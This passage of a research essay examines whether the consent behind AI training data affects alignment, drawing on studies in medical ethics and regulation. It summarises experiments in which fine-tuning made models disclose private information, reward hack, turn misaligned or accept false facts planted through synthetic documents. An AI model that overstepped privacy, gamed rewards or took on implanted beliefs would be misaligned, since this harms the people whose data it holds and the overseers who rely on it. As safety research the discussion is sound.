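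Goel and colleagues then fine-tuned copies of six models, including GPT-4.1 and the open model Llama 3 8B, on each set. They tested the fine-tuned models on PrivacyLens, a collection of 493 scenarios in which a model has private details and must choose an appropriate action. Training on the assistant that did not ask cut accuracy by an average of 70.2% relative to the same model before fine-tuning, a drop that would take a model from 90% accuracy to about 27%. Training on the assistant that asked cut accuracy by less than 1.5%.

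The models' later failures, which included telling strangers things they should not know, did not all resemble the office tasks. On a second test, which checks whether a model brings up information from earlier conversations where it does not belong, the drop was about 15%. Showing an unmodified model up to 256 examples of the more intrusive behaviour in its prompt had no significant effect, so the change seems to come from training rather than from reading the examples.

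The two sets differ in how the assistant behaves as well as in whether permission is visible. The second assistant used any material it could access, so a model that copies it will probably overstep when some of that material is sensitive. The experiment is therefore good evidence that a habit of asking can protect a privacy norm during fine-tuning. It is weaker evidence that a model responds to permission itself, because nobody compared assistants that behaved identically but had permission from different people.

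Other existing datasets had a similar effect even though they contained no lessons about access to private files. Goel and colleagues fine-tuned two smaller GPT models on them and measured the relative change on PrivacyLens.

| Fine-tuning data | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4.1-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Emotional conversations | −24.3% | −20.4% |
| The same, with the user's demographic details added | −33.3% | −22.1% |
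| The same, with demographic and financial details added | −28.5% | −24.2% |
| Customer support conversations | −17.1% | −18.9% |
| Code that prints its internal variables | −20.2% | −18.8% |

Training on school maths problems caused no measurable loss. Adding personal details to the conversations made the models worse at privacy, even though the details were irrelevant and no assistant in the training data misused them. Adding financial details on top of demographic ones did not make GPT-4o-mini any worse. On standard tests of safety and common sense, the models trained on emotional and support conversations scored almost the same or slightly better, so a developer who ran only those tests would have missed the problem.

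Consent at the time of collection does not seem to predict these losses. Paid crowd workers wrote the emotional conversations for research, whereas the support conversations came from real customers on Twitter, who presumably did not know their messages would be used to train a model. The crowd workers' data did at least as much damage. The two datasets also differ in subject and style, so this is not a controlled comparison, but it shows that data from willing contributors can make a model less protective of privacy.

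The examples that most pushed a model away from privacy were those in which someone described feelings or experiences at length and the assistant mirrored them. Removing the worst 10% of the emotional examples reduced GPT-4o-mini's loss from 24.3% to 14.9%. Covert household recordings would probably contain a lot of intimate talk, but so would conversations that people donate from therapy or a diary app. On this evidence, developers concerned about privacy norms should look at what the conversations contain as well as how they were obtained.

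### Permission that applies somewhere else

A model can also learn the wrong lesson from text in which everyone has agreed to share. In *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion* (2026), Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues fine-tuned four open models on 1,000 questions and answers about sharing material that people ought to share, such as research data or open-source code. They then asked the models questions about situations in which sharing would be wrong or need further permission, such as what a mobile app should do with its users' data.

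A judge model rated 0.2% to 2.4% of the answers as misaligned before fine-tuning and 11.9% to 31.2% afterwards. Every training answer was appropriate in its context, so a filter for bad answers would have passed them all. The harm was also narrow, since the same models gave hardly any misaligned answers to the standard questions for emergent misalignment.

Adding appropriate answers about users' privacy reliably helped, but adding general safety examples did not, even when they outnumbered the research examples four to one. Training data apparently needs to include examples of where a permission stops applying, not just examples of permission.

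Much of the text in the free-to-use corpora discussed earlier comes from settings where openness is normal. A model trained mainly on such text might carry that openness over to a medical record. Bakman and colleagues studied a small amount of concentrated fine-tuning data, and nobody has tested whether a broad pretraining corpus has the same effect.

### Labels that name a source

A developer could make permission visible by attaching a consent label to every document. Researchers have not published results on such labels, but they have studied labels for reliability and origin.

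In *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2024) replaced the names of famous people with meaningless aliases. They fine-tuned a 2.8-billion-parameter model on definitions of the aliases, such as "xyz" means Cleopatra, and on questions about the aliases. Each definition began with one of two random strings, one for definitions that agreed with the answers to the questions and the other for definitions that didn't.

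In a second stage, the model learned new definitions with the same two strings, but without any questions. When tested on the new aliases, it made more use of definitions with the string that had been reliable before. It had learned to predict both kinds equally well, but it treated those with the reliable string more as fact. The effect was small, became noticeable only in models with at least a billion parameters, and grew with model size. On one test, definitions with a new string worked better than those with the reliable one, a result that Krasheninnikov and colleagues could not explain.

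Ordinary signs of authority may have less influence. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) taught models false facts by fine-tuning them on thousands of invented documents. Attributing the claims to famous institutions, fictional ones or nobody did not change how far the models accepted them. This is compatible with the first experiment, where the strings had helped the model predict answers, because nothing in the second trained it to favor claims attributed to a well-known university.

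A consent label would help a model to predict text only if people speak differently when they have agreed. *Steerable by Design* (2026) gives a formula for text from two sources, and it works equally well for donated and covertly recorded conversations. A model without labels has to guess the source from the words so far:

P(next word | text) = Σ P(next word | text, source) × P(source | text)

Suppose that, at a certain point in a quarrel, an insult follows in 5% of donated conversations and 25% of covertly recorded ones, and that the opening lines suggest a 40% chance that the recording was covert. A model trained without source labels should average over the two sources and predict an insult with probability 0.6 × 0.05 + 0.4 × 0.25, or 13%. A model trained with labels should predict 5% or 25%, depending on the label. A developer could then use the label for donated conversations to get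 politer responses, even though the model had also learned from the secret recordings.

A label can help a model during training regardless of what the label means. *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (2025) reports that putting each web page's address before its text made training more efficient and allowed researchers to steer the finished model with an address. Experiments with scrambled addresses indicated that the benefit came mainly from grouping pages by source. A model could therefore use a consent label to group documents without connecting the label to anyone's wishes.

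Developers already use such labels on a large scale. *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026) describes an open model whose pretraining examples began with their content type, language, domain and source, so adding a field for consent would be technically easy. However, *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?* (2025), which used artificial languages with known rules, found that models trained with labels were worse at working out from a short passage what kind of text they were reading. If the same holds for private conversations, a model trained with consent labels might be worse at recognising unlabelled text that was shared in confidence.

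A label also does not guarantee that a model will respect it. *Provenance and Authorization in Autobiographical Language Models* (2026) points out that the usual training objective rewards fitting the text, not following a rule about who may use it. A model can learn exactly what people say in letters marked "private" and repeat it to anyone who asks.

### Whose permission the model sees

In all the experiments on requests and inoculation, permission comes from someone in the example who instructs the assistant. A user asks for insecure code, or a developer tells the assistant to be malicious. In Goel and colleagues' office tasks, the user decides whether the assistant may open the files. None of these people represents the person whose data a developer took.

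The difference could matter a great deal. Fine-tuning teaches the model to act as the assistant, and a user's request changes the meaning of what the assistant does. But if someone records a couple's argument without their consent, that reflects badly on the person who planted the microphone, not on the couple whose words the model learns to predict. On the inference account, training should make the model more like the author of the text, which here means the couple rather than the person who recorded them.

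The absence of consent would be more relevant when the assistant itself handles the data. Suppose a user uploads a secret recording of a colleague and the assistant summarises it without objection. The user has given permission but the colleague hasn't, so the assistant is itself acting without the colleague's consent. A model trained on many such examples might learn that a user's wishes override everyone else's. Goel and colleagues' finding makes this plausible, although their tasks did not separate the user's permission from that of the other people in the files.

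### What a model has read about its own training

A model could also learn about missing permission from news stories and court filings that accuse developers, sometimes its own, of taking books, posts and recordings without asking.

Fine-tuning on documents can change what a model takes to be true. Slocum and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.3 70B on 40,000 invented documents for each false fact, mixed with the same number of ordinary web pages. A model trained on documents saying cakes bake at 450°F instead of 350°F used 450°F when it wrote code for a smart oven. Such beliefs usually appeared after 2,000 to 10,000 documents and often persisted after an argument with another model. A model could presumably come to believe a plausible claim about where its training data came from in the same way.

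It is less clear whether such a belief would change the model's values. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) describes an attempt to prevent emergent misalignment by using invented documents to teach models that reward hacking is compatible with good behaviour. The models accepted the claim, even under adversarial questioning, and described their own reward hacking more favourably. But they still became misaligned when they learned to reward hack. Stating in the prompt during training that reward hacking was permitted did protect them, leaving them about as aligned as models that had never learned to reward hack.

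O'Brien, Young and colleagues (2026), in *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms*, had more success by connecting the documents to the later examples. They trained a 120-billion-parameter base model on documents about a special mode, marked by an invented word, in which AIs may behave unsafely for research. They then fine-tuned it on examples of risky advice, with an instruction saying it was in this mode. When tested without the invented word, it gave risky advice 21% of the time, compared with 49% for a model that received the same instruction but not the documents. On broader tests, its misalignment rate was 17%, compared with 41% for the other model.

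Ordinary inoculation prompts reduced risky advice more than this method did, the results did not hold up reliably in models with 30 billion and 550 billion parameters, and prompts similar to the training instruction could bring the misbehaviour back. Still, the contrast with *Shallow Beliefs* suggests that a general belief has more effect when something in each training example refers to it. If so, a model trained on text saying that its developer took data without asking may be less affected than one trained with a notice beside every conversation used without consent.

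None of these studies taught a model anything about how its own data had been obtained, and it is unclear which way the effect would go. A model might learn from critical news coverage that taking people's words without asking is wrong, or it might learn that successful companies do it routinely. Asking the model whether its developer behaved well would mostly test its knowledge of the coverage. A better test of its values would be whether it helps a landlord hide a microphone in a tenant's kitchen.

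### The missing experiment

No published experiment appears to have trained models on identical personal text and varied only a statement about whether the people in it consented. Such an experiment would be the most direct test of this route, and researchers could run a small version with existing methods.

Researchers would start with conversations whose donors had agreed to the experiment, including its use of false statements about their consent. Using real covert recordings would be wrong, and it would also spoil the comparison because the conversations themselves would differ. Each model would learn from the same conversations in the same order, with one of these statements at the start of every conversation.

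| Statement before each conversation | What it helps to separate |
|---|---|
| The speakers knew about the recording and agreed to its use to train AI | Consent |
| The speakers knew about the recording but refused this use | Refusal, with awareness held constant |
| The speakers did not know about the recording | Lack of awareness |
| The recorder stood on the kitchen table | The effect of having any statement |
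| None | The effect of the conversations alone |

The statements should be equally long. The loss should cover only the conversations, so that the models don't learn to write consent notices. Using several wordings of each statement would make it less likely that one odd phrase determined the result. The sentence about the kitchen table serves the same purpose as Tan and colleagues' control prompt, which resembled a working prompt but did not describe the behaviour.

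The same conversations follow every statement, so the statement contains no information about what the speakers will say, and the best possible prediction of the next word is the same for all five models. If the models' values still differed, the cause would have to be how the statement changed what each model learned, as in inoculation, rather than a real difference between people who consent and people who refuse.

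In a second version, an assistant would work with the conversations, for instance by summarising them for a user. The researchers could separately vary whether the user has told the assistant to go ahead and whether the speakers have agreed, giving four datasets with identical summaries. If only the user's permission changed the model, the existing results on requests would be weak evidence about consent in data collection. If the speakers' permission changed the model, that would be the first direct evidence that a model learns from the consent of the people in its data.

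The tests should include contextual privacy, requests for help with secret recording, and ordinary moral advice unrelated to data. Dubiński and colleagues' results show why researchers should ask each question in three ways: with no statement about consent, with the statement used in training, and with its opposite. A model that behaved well without a statement might still behave differently whenever a user mentioned consent.

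Each statement would need several training runs. If *s* is the standard deviation between repeated runs and *d* is the smallest difference worth detecting, the usual approximation for the number of runs per statement is

*n* ≈ 16 × *s*² / *d*²

Suppose the rate of misaligned answers varies by two percentage points between runs, and the researchers want to detect a difference of three points between two statements. They need about seven runs per statement, or 35 models in all. This gives them an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of that size at the conventional 5% threshold. Goel and colleagues' experiments suggest that fine-tuning each model on a few thousand examples can have a large effect.

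Running the missing experiment in pretraining would cost more, but a similar design already exists. *MAPLE* (2026) describes ten 500-million-parameter models trained on the same news articles, with or without the web address, country and continent at the top. The researchers kept the amount of data and the model design the same, and tested the models both with and without those details in the prompt. Replacing the country with a consent statement would turn this design into that experiment.

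A null result would show only that a model of that size does not learn much from the notice itself. It would not show that covert data are harmless, because the design deliberately removes every difference in what people say. To find out how the notice and the content work together, researchers would also need to compare two sets of conversations whose notices are true. One set would be donated conversations with their real consent forms, and the other would come from people who learned of the recording afterwards and allowed its use in this one study.

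## Whether data provenance should count in alignment

Developers have to decide which data to use and what to record about it before that experiment can be done. There are at least four views on whether the way they got the data should affect these decisions for alignment reasons as well as legal ones.

- On the content-only view, alignment depends on what the data contain, and consent is a matter for privacy, copyright and labour law. This is more often a working assumption than a position anyone defends. It fits the common practice, which Longpre and colleagues criticise, of bundling datasets without tracking their sources.
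- On the evidence view, provenance helps developers to interpret data and correct their errors. Longpre and colleagues argue that developers need it to anticipate how a model will behave and where it will fail.
- On the fairness view, a model meant to reflect people's values must stand in a fair relation to those people, so their consent is part of alignment. Gabriel and Keeling, in *A Matter of Principle?* (2025), come closest to this, although they write about the people an AI affects rather than the people whose data it learns from.
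- Pistilli and Trevelin and Brown and colleagues doubt that individual consent can carry this much weight, because nobody can foresee what a model will do with the data.

### What the content leaves out

The content-only view has a good argument behind it, since identical files used in the same way produce the same model, whatever their history. But alignment also depends on whether the model's behaviour is what people want, and here the file is not enough. In general,

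P(what people want | data, provenance) ≠ P(what people want | data)

Suppose labellers chose a cautious answer over a frank one in 58% of the comparisons in a dataset. If they were free to say what they thought, the dataset is good evidence that most people like them prefer caution. But suppose a third of them feared dismissal and always chose the cautious answer because they thought the client wanted it. Then the other labellers chose caution only 37% of the time, so most of their choices were for frankness. Training on the dataset would produce the same reward model in both cases, but the model would be right about people's preferences only in the first.

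A defender of the content-only view could reply that the developer should test the finished model against new judgements from other people. This would work if those people were free to disagree, but the developer can only tell whether they were by checking the provenance of their judgements.

Provenance can also help explain a model's faults. In the opt-out experiments, researchers knew which sites had refused, so they could suspect that missing newspapers had made a model easier to mislead. It is better to have this information before training, because Longpre and colleagues note that methods for removing the influence of particular data from a finished model often leave some of that influence behind or damage other abilities.

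The evidence view, however, gives consent no weight of its own. Most people who transcribed old books through reCAPTCHA did so accurately without knowing they were transcribing anything. Someone who cares about provenance only as evidence has no reason to prefer transcriptions from willing volunteers over theirs.

### The debate over data from Nazi experiments

Doctors and ethicists have argued for decades about whether to use data obtained by torturing prisoners. That case is far more extreme than collecting forum posts, and the comparison is useful only because the medical debate contains two questions that are easy to confuse. One is whether unethically obtained data are unreliable. The other is whether it is wrong to use them if they are reliable.

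Nazi doctors at the Dachau concentration camp kept prisoners in tanks of ice water or left them naked in freezing weather to learn how people die of cold and how to revive them. The German air force wanted to save pilots shot down over the North Sea. Caplan (2021) reports in *How Should We Regard Information Gathered in Nazi Experiments?* that the doctors used 300 to 400 prisoners and killed about 80.

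Robert Berger, a surgeon who reviewed the experiments in 1990, thought the results were worthless. *Is prehospital use of active external warming dangerous for patients*, a review of treatments for hypothermia, quotes him as saying that the project had no orderly protocol and its report was "riddled with inconsistencies". He also found evidence of falsified data. Other critics point out that the prisoners were starving, so their bodies may have cooled differently from those of healthy pilots.

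The physiologist Robert Pozos disagreed, concluding in *Nazi Hypothermia Research* that "Bad ethics and bad science do not go hand-in-hand". He argues that trained scientists took part, and that the cooling curves of prisoners who survived fell within the range for American airmen rescued from cold water. Later studies on volunteers supported two of the findings, that another person's body heat is a poor way to rewarm someone and that alcohol doesn't change how fast a person cools. The volunteers did not get nearly as cold as the prisoners, so these studies can't confirm the most extreme results.

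Yet Pozos concludes that scientists should not use the data as a benchmark, because doing so would treat the people who died as physiological specimens. Berger's objection would lose its force if somebody showed that the measurements were sound, but Pozos objects even though he already thinks they largely are.

An anatomical atlas raises the second question more directly because few people doubt its accuracy. Its illustrators drew nerves from the bodies of people executed by the Nazis. *AMA Code of Medical Ethics’ Opinions* (Schweikart and Chaet, 2021) describes a surgeon who consulted the atlas before operating on a patient with unbearable nerve pain, who then became pain-free for the first time in years.

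Under the American Medical Association's code, doctors should "virtually never" publish data from such experiments. The code allows a rare exception when rigorous analysis has validated the data, no other data of the kind exist, and people would certainly die without them. Anyone who uses the exception must disclose where the data came from, describe the wrong that was done, give compelling reasons for using the data, and pay respect to the victims. Caplan would also permit using the data when there is no other way to prevent disability or intense suffering.

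Some writers are more permissive. Gans, in *Don't Use Nazi Data*, replies to an article by Alan Nixon whose title, "If The Data's Good, Use It - Regardless Of The Source", summarizes the content-only view. Gans does not want to ban the data, but thinks Nixon conflates separate issues. Farahani and Janhonen (2024), in *Indignity of Nazi data*, explain that calling numbers morally neutral doesn't answer the critics, because they object to people using the numbers.

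Farahani and Janhonen also discuss how later researchers might learn that they can do something terrible and still have colleagues use the results. By contrast, *The ‘Ethical’ COVID-19 Vaccine is the One that Preserves Lives* argues that benefiting from unethical past research is acceptable, and even required, when the benefits are large enough. The two arguments are partly compatible, since using old data may encourage new abuses in some fields and not in others.

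A case from Berlin shows how wrongful sourcing can damage the record. The anatomist Hermann Stieve studied the reproductive organs of women whom the Nazis had executed. After the war, the authorities let him keep publishing only if he concealed the identities of political victims. Winkelmann and Freiberger (2022), in *Anatomist Hermann Stieve used Nazi victims for his research*, traced 33 of the women and found that he had given the correct verdict for only two. He attributed six deaths to air raids or suicide. Winkelmann and Freiberger found no proof that he had faked the clinical findings, but he had a strong motive to lie about where the findings came from.

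### Carrying the two questions over to training data

Some of the reasons for doubting medical data also apply to training data. What workers say when they fear for their jobs may not reflect what people think, much as data from starving prisoners did not reliably show how healthy pilots would respond. A developer who has taken private messages also has a reason to describe them vaguely as "web data" or "partner data", which makes such errors harder for others to find.

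But neither field supports a general rule that data taken without consent are unreliable. Covert recordings may be more accurate than donated ones for some purposes, because the speakers didn't know they were being recorded. Reliability depends on the dataset and what it is used for.

The question of wrongness changes more. The harm to someone whose conversation ends up in a training set is usually far smaller than the harm in the medical cases, which weakens the case for a near-total ban. But the Dachau experiments ended more than eighty years ago, and ignoring their results can't prevent them, whereas a company that buys covert recordings today pays the supplier to make more. *When Research Serves Good Purposes*, which discusses medical research, argues that stricter rules on ill-gotten data would deter abuse while still allowing some use. This argument is stronger when the collection is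 ongoing.

Disclosure is also harder for a model. A medical author can put a note beside a graph, but a model's answer draws on millions of documents, and usually nobody can say which of them shaped it. Caplan worries that tainted information becomes part of general knowledge "silently", and the hypothermia review gives a possible example. Doctors at Dachau thought that a continuing fall in body temperature might cause dangerous heart rhythms, and many later papers warned against actively warming patients from outside, even though the experiments had been discredited. Pretraining mixes sources far more thoroughly than medical textbooks do, so a developer would have to disclose the origin of data for the model as a whole.

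### Fair treatment of the people behind the data

Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, argues that because people disagree so much about morality, the main task is to find fair principles for AI that they can endorse on reflection, rather than the true moral principles. In a later paper, Gabriel and Keeling say that developers need to justify an AI's operation to the people it affects, and that the right principles are those that result from a fair process.

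Applying this to data requires a further step. When a developer uses people's words or judgements to decide what a model should favour, those people become part of the process. If they don't know about it, they have no say in how the developer uses their influence. For example, a man who complains about his neighbours in a message to his sister isn't giving his view on how an AI should treat neighbours.

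Making consent a requirement for alignment has two problems. First, a model can treat people fairly without learning from them, and it should, since babies and people without internet access supply little data. Second, consent from contributors doesn't guarantee fairness to anyone else. For example, a model trained only on donated conversations might serve the donors well and ignore the people who refused.

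Willing participation also does not settle who should decide moral questions. According to MINT Lab's *Paper in AI & Society* (2025), philosophers Nick Schuster and Daniel Kilov argue that crowdsourcing, human feedback and written AI constitutions do not give a model's answers political legitimacy when reasonable people disagree.

A narrower version of the fairness view seems more plausible. Coyne distinguishes annotators who provide evidence from those who decide as representatives of the public. If a developer claims that the public chose a model's values, the claim is true only if the people involved knew they were choosing and could have declined, so it depends partly on consent. Consent matters much less when a developer only wants evidence, such as how often neighbours quarrel, because evidence mainly has to be accurate.

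Public opinion is also relevant because the fairness view concerns what developers could justify to people. In *Do as I Say, Not as You Do*, Loakman and Lin (2026) asked AI practitioners and members of the public whether companies should be able to train AI on public data without the explicit consent of copyright holders.

| | Opposed | In favour |
|---|---|---|
| AI practitioners (76 people) | 64% | 31% |
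| General public (212 people) | 90% | 4% |

Loakman and Lin suggest that practitioners may see licensing as slow and expensive, and may gain professionally from building products faster. Members of the public may not think better AI makes up for companies profiting from other people's unpaid work.

In 2025, the survey collected answers from volunteers recruited through university mailing lists, social media and a survey exchange site, most of whom lived in Europe. The exact percentages may not hold for a wider population, but a 90% majority is hard to attribute to recruitment alone. It is evidence that most people would reject the current practice. It doesn't show that respondents expect the practice to give models worse values, since they could have been thinking only about payment or ownership. They also answered on a five-point scale, which doesn't amount to the reflective endorsement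 that Gabriel has in mind.

### When nobody can foresee the uses

Pistilli and Trevelin describe a "consent gap" between what people agree to when they hand over data and what an AI later does with it. One cause is that data reveal things the person never disclosed. They give the example of Target, an American retailer, which predicted pregnancies from purchases such as vitamins and unscented products. A father complained about the baby advertisements sent to his teenage daughter, and then found out she was pregnant. Asking for consent again for each new use is difficult because a company that builds on someone else's model often has no access to the original dataset and doesn't know whom to ask.

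Brown and colleagues ask whether users can give informed consent and answer "Mostly not". They imagine a chat app that lets people choose which of their messages may be used to train a model. Even experts only partly understand what a model might memorise, so users could not make an informed choice. Private information also often belongs to several people, all of whom would have to agree. If each of ten people in a group chat has an independent 80% chance of agreeing, the chance that all ten do is 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%. The chats that everyone agreed to share would probably be unusually dull, so stricter consent rules would also increase selection bias.

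Brown and colleagues would instead train general models only on text that people meant for the public. Developers could then fine-tune a separate copy on a user's private messages, for that user alone.

This is a strong objection to any version of the fairness view that relies on individual consent forms, but a much weaker one to the evidence view. To interpret a recording, a developer needs to know whether the speakers knew about the microphone and could have turned it off, not whether they foresaw every product that might use their words.

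Groups could handle some decisions that individual consent handles badly. For medical data from unethical research, Farahani and Janhonen propose a review board of bioethicists, physicians and other specialists, together with representatives of the victims. A similar board for training data could include elected contributors and consider new uses as they come up, which a consent form signed at the start cannot do. The board would be a different kind of protection rather than a better form of individual consent, because it could approve a use that some contributors would have refused.

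### Accurate data that nobody agreed to give

The four views disagree most clearly when respecting consent makes data less accurate. In the earlier example, 30% of household conversations contained a quarrel about money, but only 17.6% of the conversations people released did. Secret recordings of a random sample of homes would give a figure close to 30%.

| View | Secret but representative recordings | Donated but unrepresentative recordings |
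|---|---|---|
| Content only | Use them for alignment, unless the law forbids it | Correct them or look for better data |
| Provenance as evidence | Use them with a note that the speakers were unaware | Correct them with the help of refusal rates |
| Fairness | Do not use them to choose a model's values | Use them, and find ways to include those who refused |
| Limits of individual consent | Do not use them, because the speakers meant them to be private | Do not assume that the donors' agreement settles the matter |

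Supporters of covert data are right that a more peaceful dataset is not automatically better. A model that has learned that couples rarely quarrel about money might give poor advice to a couple who do. Supporters of consent would be wrong to deny this drawback.

Still, accuracy is not enough to justify secret recording, because it only makes the data reliable. Pozos thought the Dachau measurements were largely accurate but had a reason not to use them. Secret recordings also show only what people do, so a developer who wants to know what they would endorse has to ask them.

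The developer may not need secret recordings. The American Medical Association's exception applies only when no other data of the kind exist, and low agreement to share household conversations may partly reflect bad terms. Suppose better pay, strong security and the right to delete any recording after hearing it persuaded people to release 80% of conversations with a quarrel about money and 90% of the others. Quarrels would then appear in 0.24/0.87, or 27.6%, of the released conversations, which removes most of the error without recording anyone in secret. These numbers are invented, but a company could find the real ones by trying different terms. The ultimatum-game experiments showed that correcting for awareness doesn't require secret recording either.

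Covert collection also tends to undermine its own accuracy, because it depends on people believing that nobody is recording them. After the first leak or lawsuit, some people will start to watch what they say around every television and pair of glasses, including those that record nothing. The developer benefits from the secret recordings but makes ordinary behaviour harder for everyone to study later.

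Finally, the medical exception covers only existing data. It does not permit a new experiment on unwilling people, however valuable the results would be. Someone who thinks a developer may use an old archive of covert recordings would need a separate argument for making a new one.

The case for an exception is strongest where consent is almost impossible to get and lives are at stake. A system that recognises domestic violence might need recordings that no abuser would donate. But some victims have recorded the abuse and might choose to share the recordings, so even here a developer should first find out how much material people would willingly provide.

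### What records contain and what they would need

The European Union's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to disclose some information about provenance by publishing a summary of the content they used for training. According to datos.gob.es (2025), a Spanish government site, this requirement has applied to new models since August 2, 2025, and providers of older ones have until August 2, 2027 to comply. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) is meant to set a "common minimal baseline" for these summaries.

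California's Assembly Bill 2013 took effect on January 1, 2026. Goodwin (2026) explains that it covers generative AI systems released since January 2022 and requires high-level summaries of their training data with 12 categories of information. These include where the data came from, when the developer collected them, and whether they contain copyrighted material or personal information, according to Tech Newsday's *Judge rejects xAI bid to block California AI training data transparency law* (2026). xAI sued, arguing that the law exposes trade secrets and compels speech. A judge declined in March 2026 to suspend the law, and xAI appealed.

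Researchers in the Data Provenance Initiative, which Longpre and colleagues describe, have kept more detailed records that trace the properties, permissions and lineage of individual datasets. Such records matter particularly for fine-tuning, because developers often use fine-tuning datasets in ways their licences don't allow.

Regulators have sometimes gone beyond requiring disclosure and ordered companies to delete models. In a 2021 settlement with the US Federal Trade Commission, the photo storage company Everalbum had to destroy facial recognition models it had developed with users' photos. The commission had accused it of misleading users about facial recognition and about deleting their pictures. A 2022 settlement required WW, formerly Weight Watchers, to destroy algorithms built with data it had allegedly collected from children without their parents' permission. Both orders were based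 on how the companies had obtained the data, regardless of how well the models worked. Someone who holds the content-only view can accept such orders as consumer protection. The orders keep companies from profiting from taking data, which critics of ill-gotten medical data also want, but they are not evidence that the deleted models had bad values.

For alignment, records would need to cover the conditions under which people spoke or judged.

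| What to record | What it would help a developer to do |
|---|---|
| Whether people knew about the recording and the training | Separate what they value from the effect of being observed |
| Whether they could refuse, and how many did | Work out how large the selection bias could be |
| Their pay, time limits and risk of dismissal | Check whether pressured labels differ from others |
| The instructions they received | Tell their own judgement from the client's |

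The refusal rate is easy to record and helps bound the share of all conversations that contain a quarrel. Let *c* be the share of conversations that people release and *m* the share of released conversations that contain a quarrel. The true share is at least *cm*, if none of the withheld conversations contains a quarrel, and at most *cm* + (1 − *c*), if all of them do.

Under the original terms, people released 34% of conversations, so the true share of conversations containing a quarrel could be from 6% to 72%. Under the better terms, they released 87%, which narrows the range to 24–37%. A developer who knows only that 17.6% of the released conversations contain a quarrel can't tell which terms applied.

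Most of these details don't have to identify anyone. A record could show that a batch of labels came from 400 people who earned a fixed hourly wage, had 15 minutes for each task and could skip any question without losing pay. It could also include the instructions they received, unchanged.

Such a record is useful only if it is true, and a developer may be as reluctant to write "the raters thought we would dismiss them" as Stieve was to write "executed for stealing from army parcels". Outside auditors could check the record by contacting a random sample of labellers and asking them, without the employer present, what they knew and what would have happened if they had refused.
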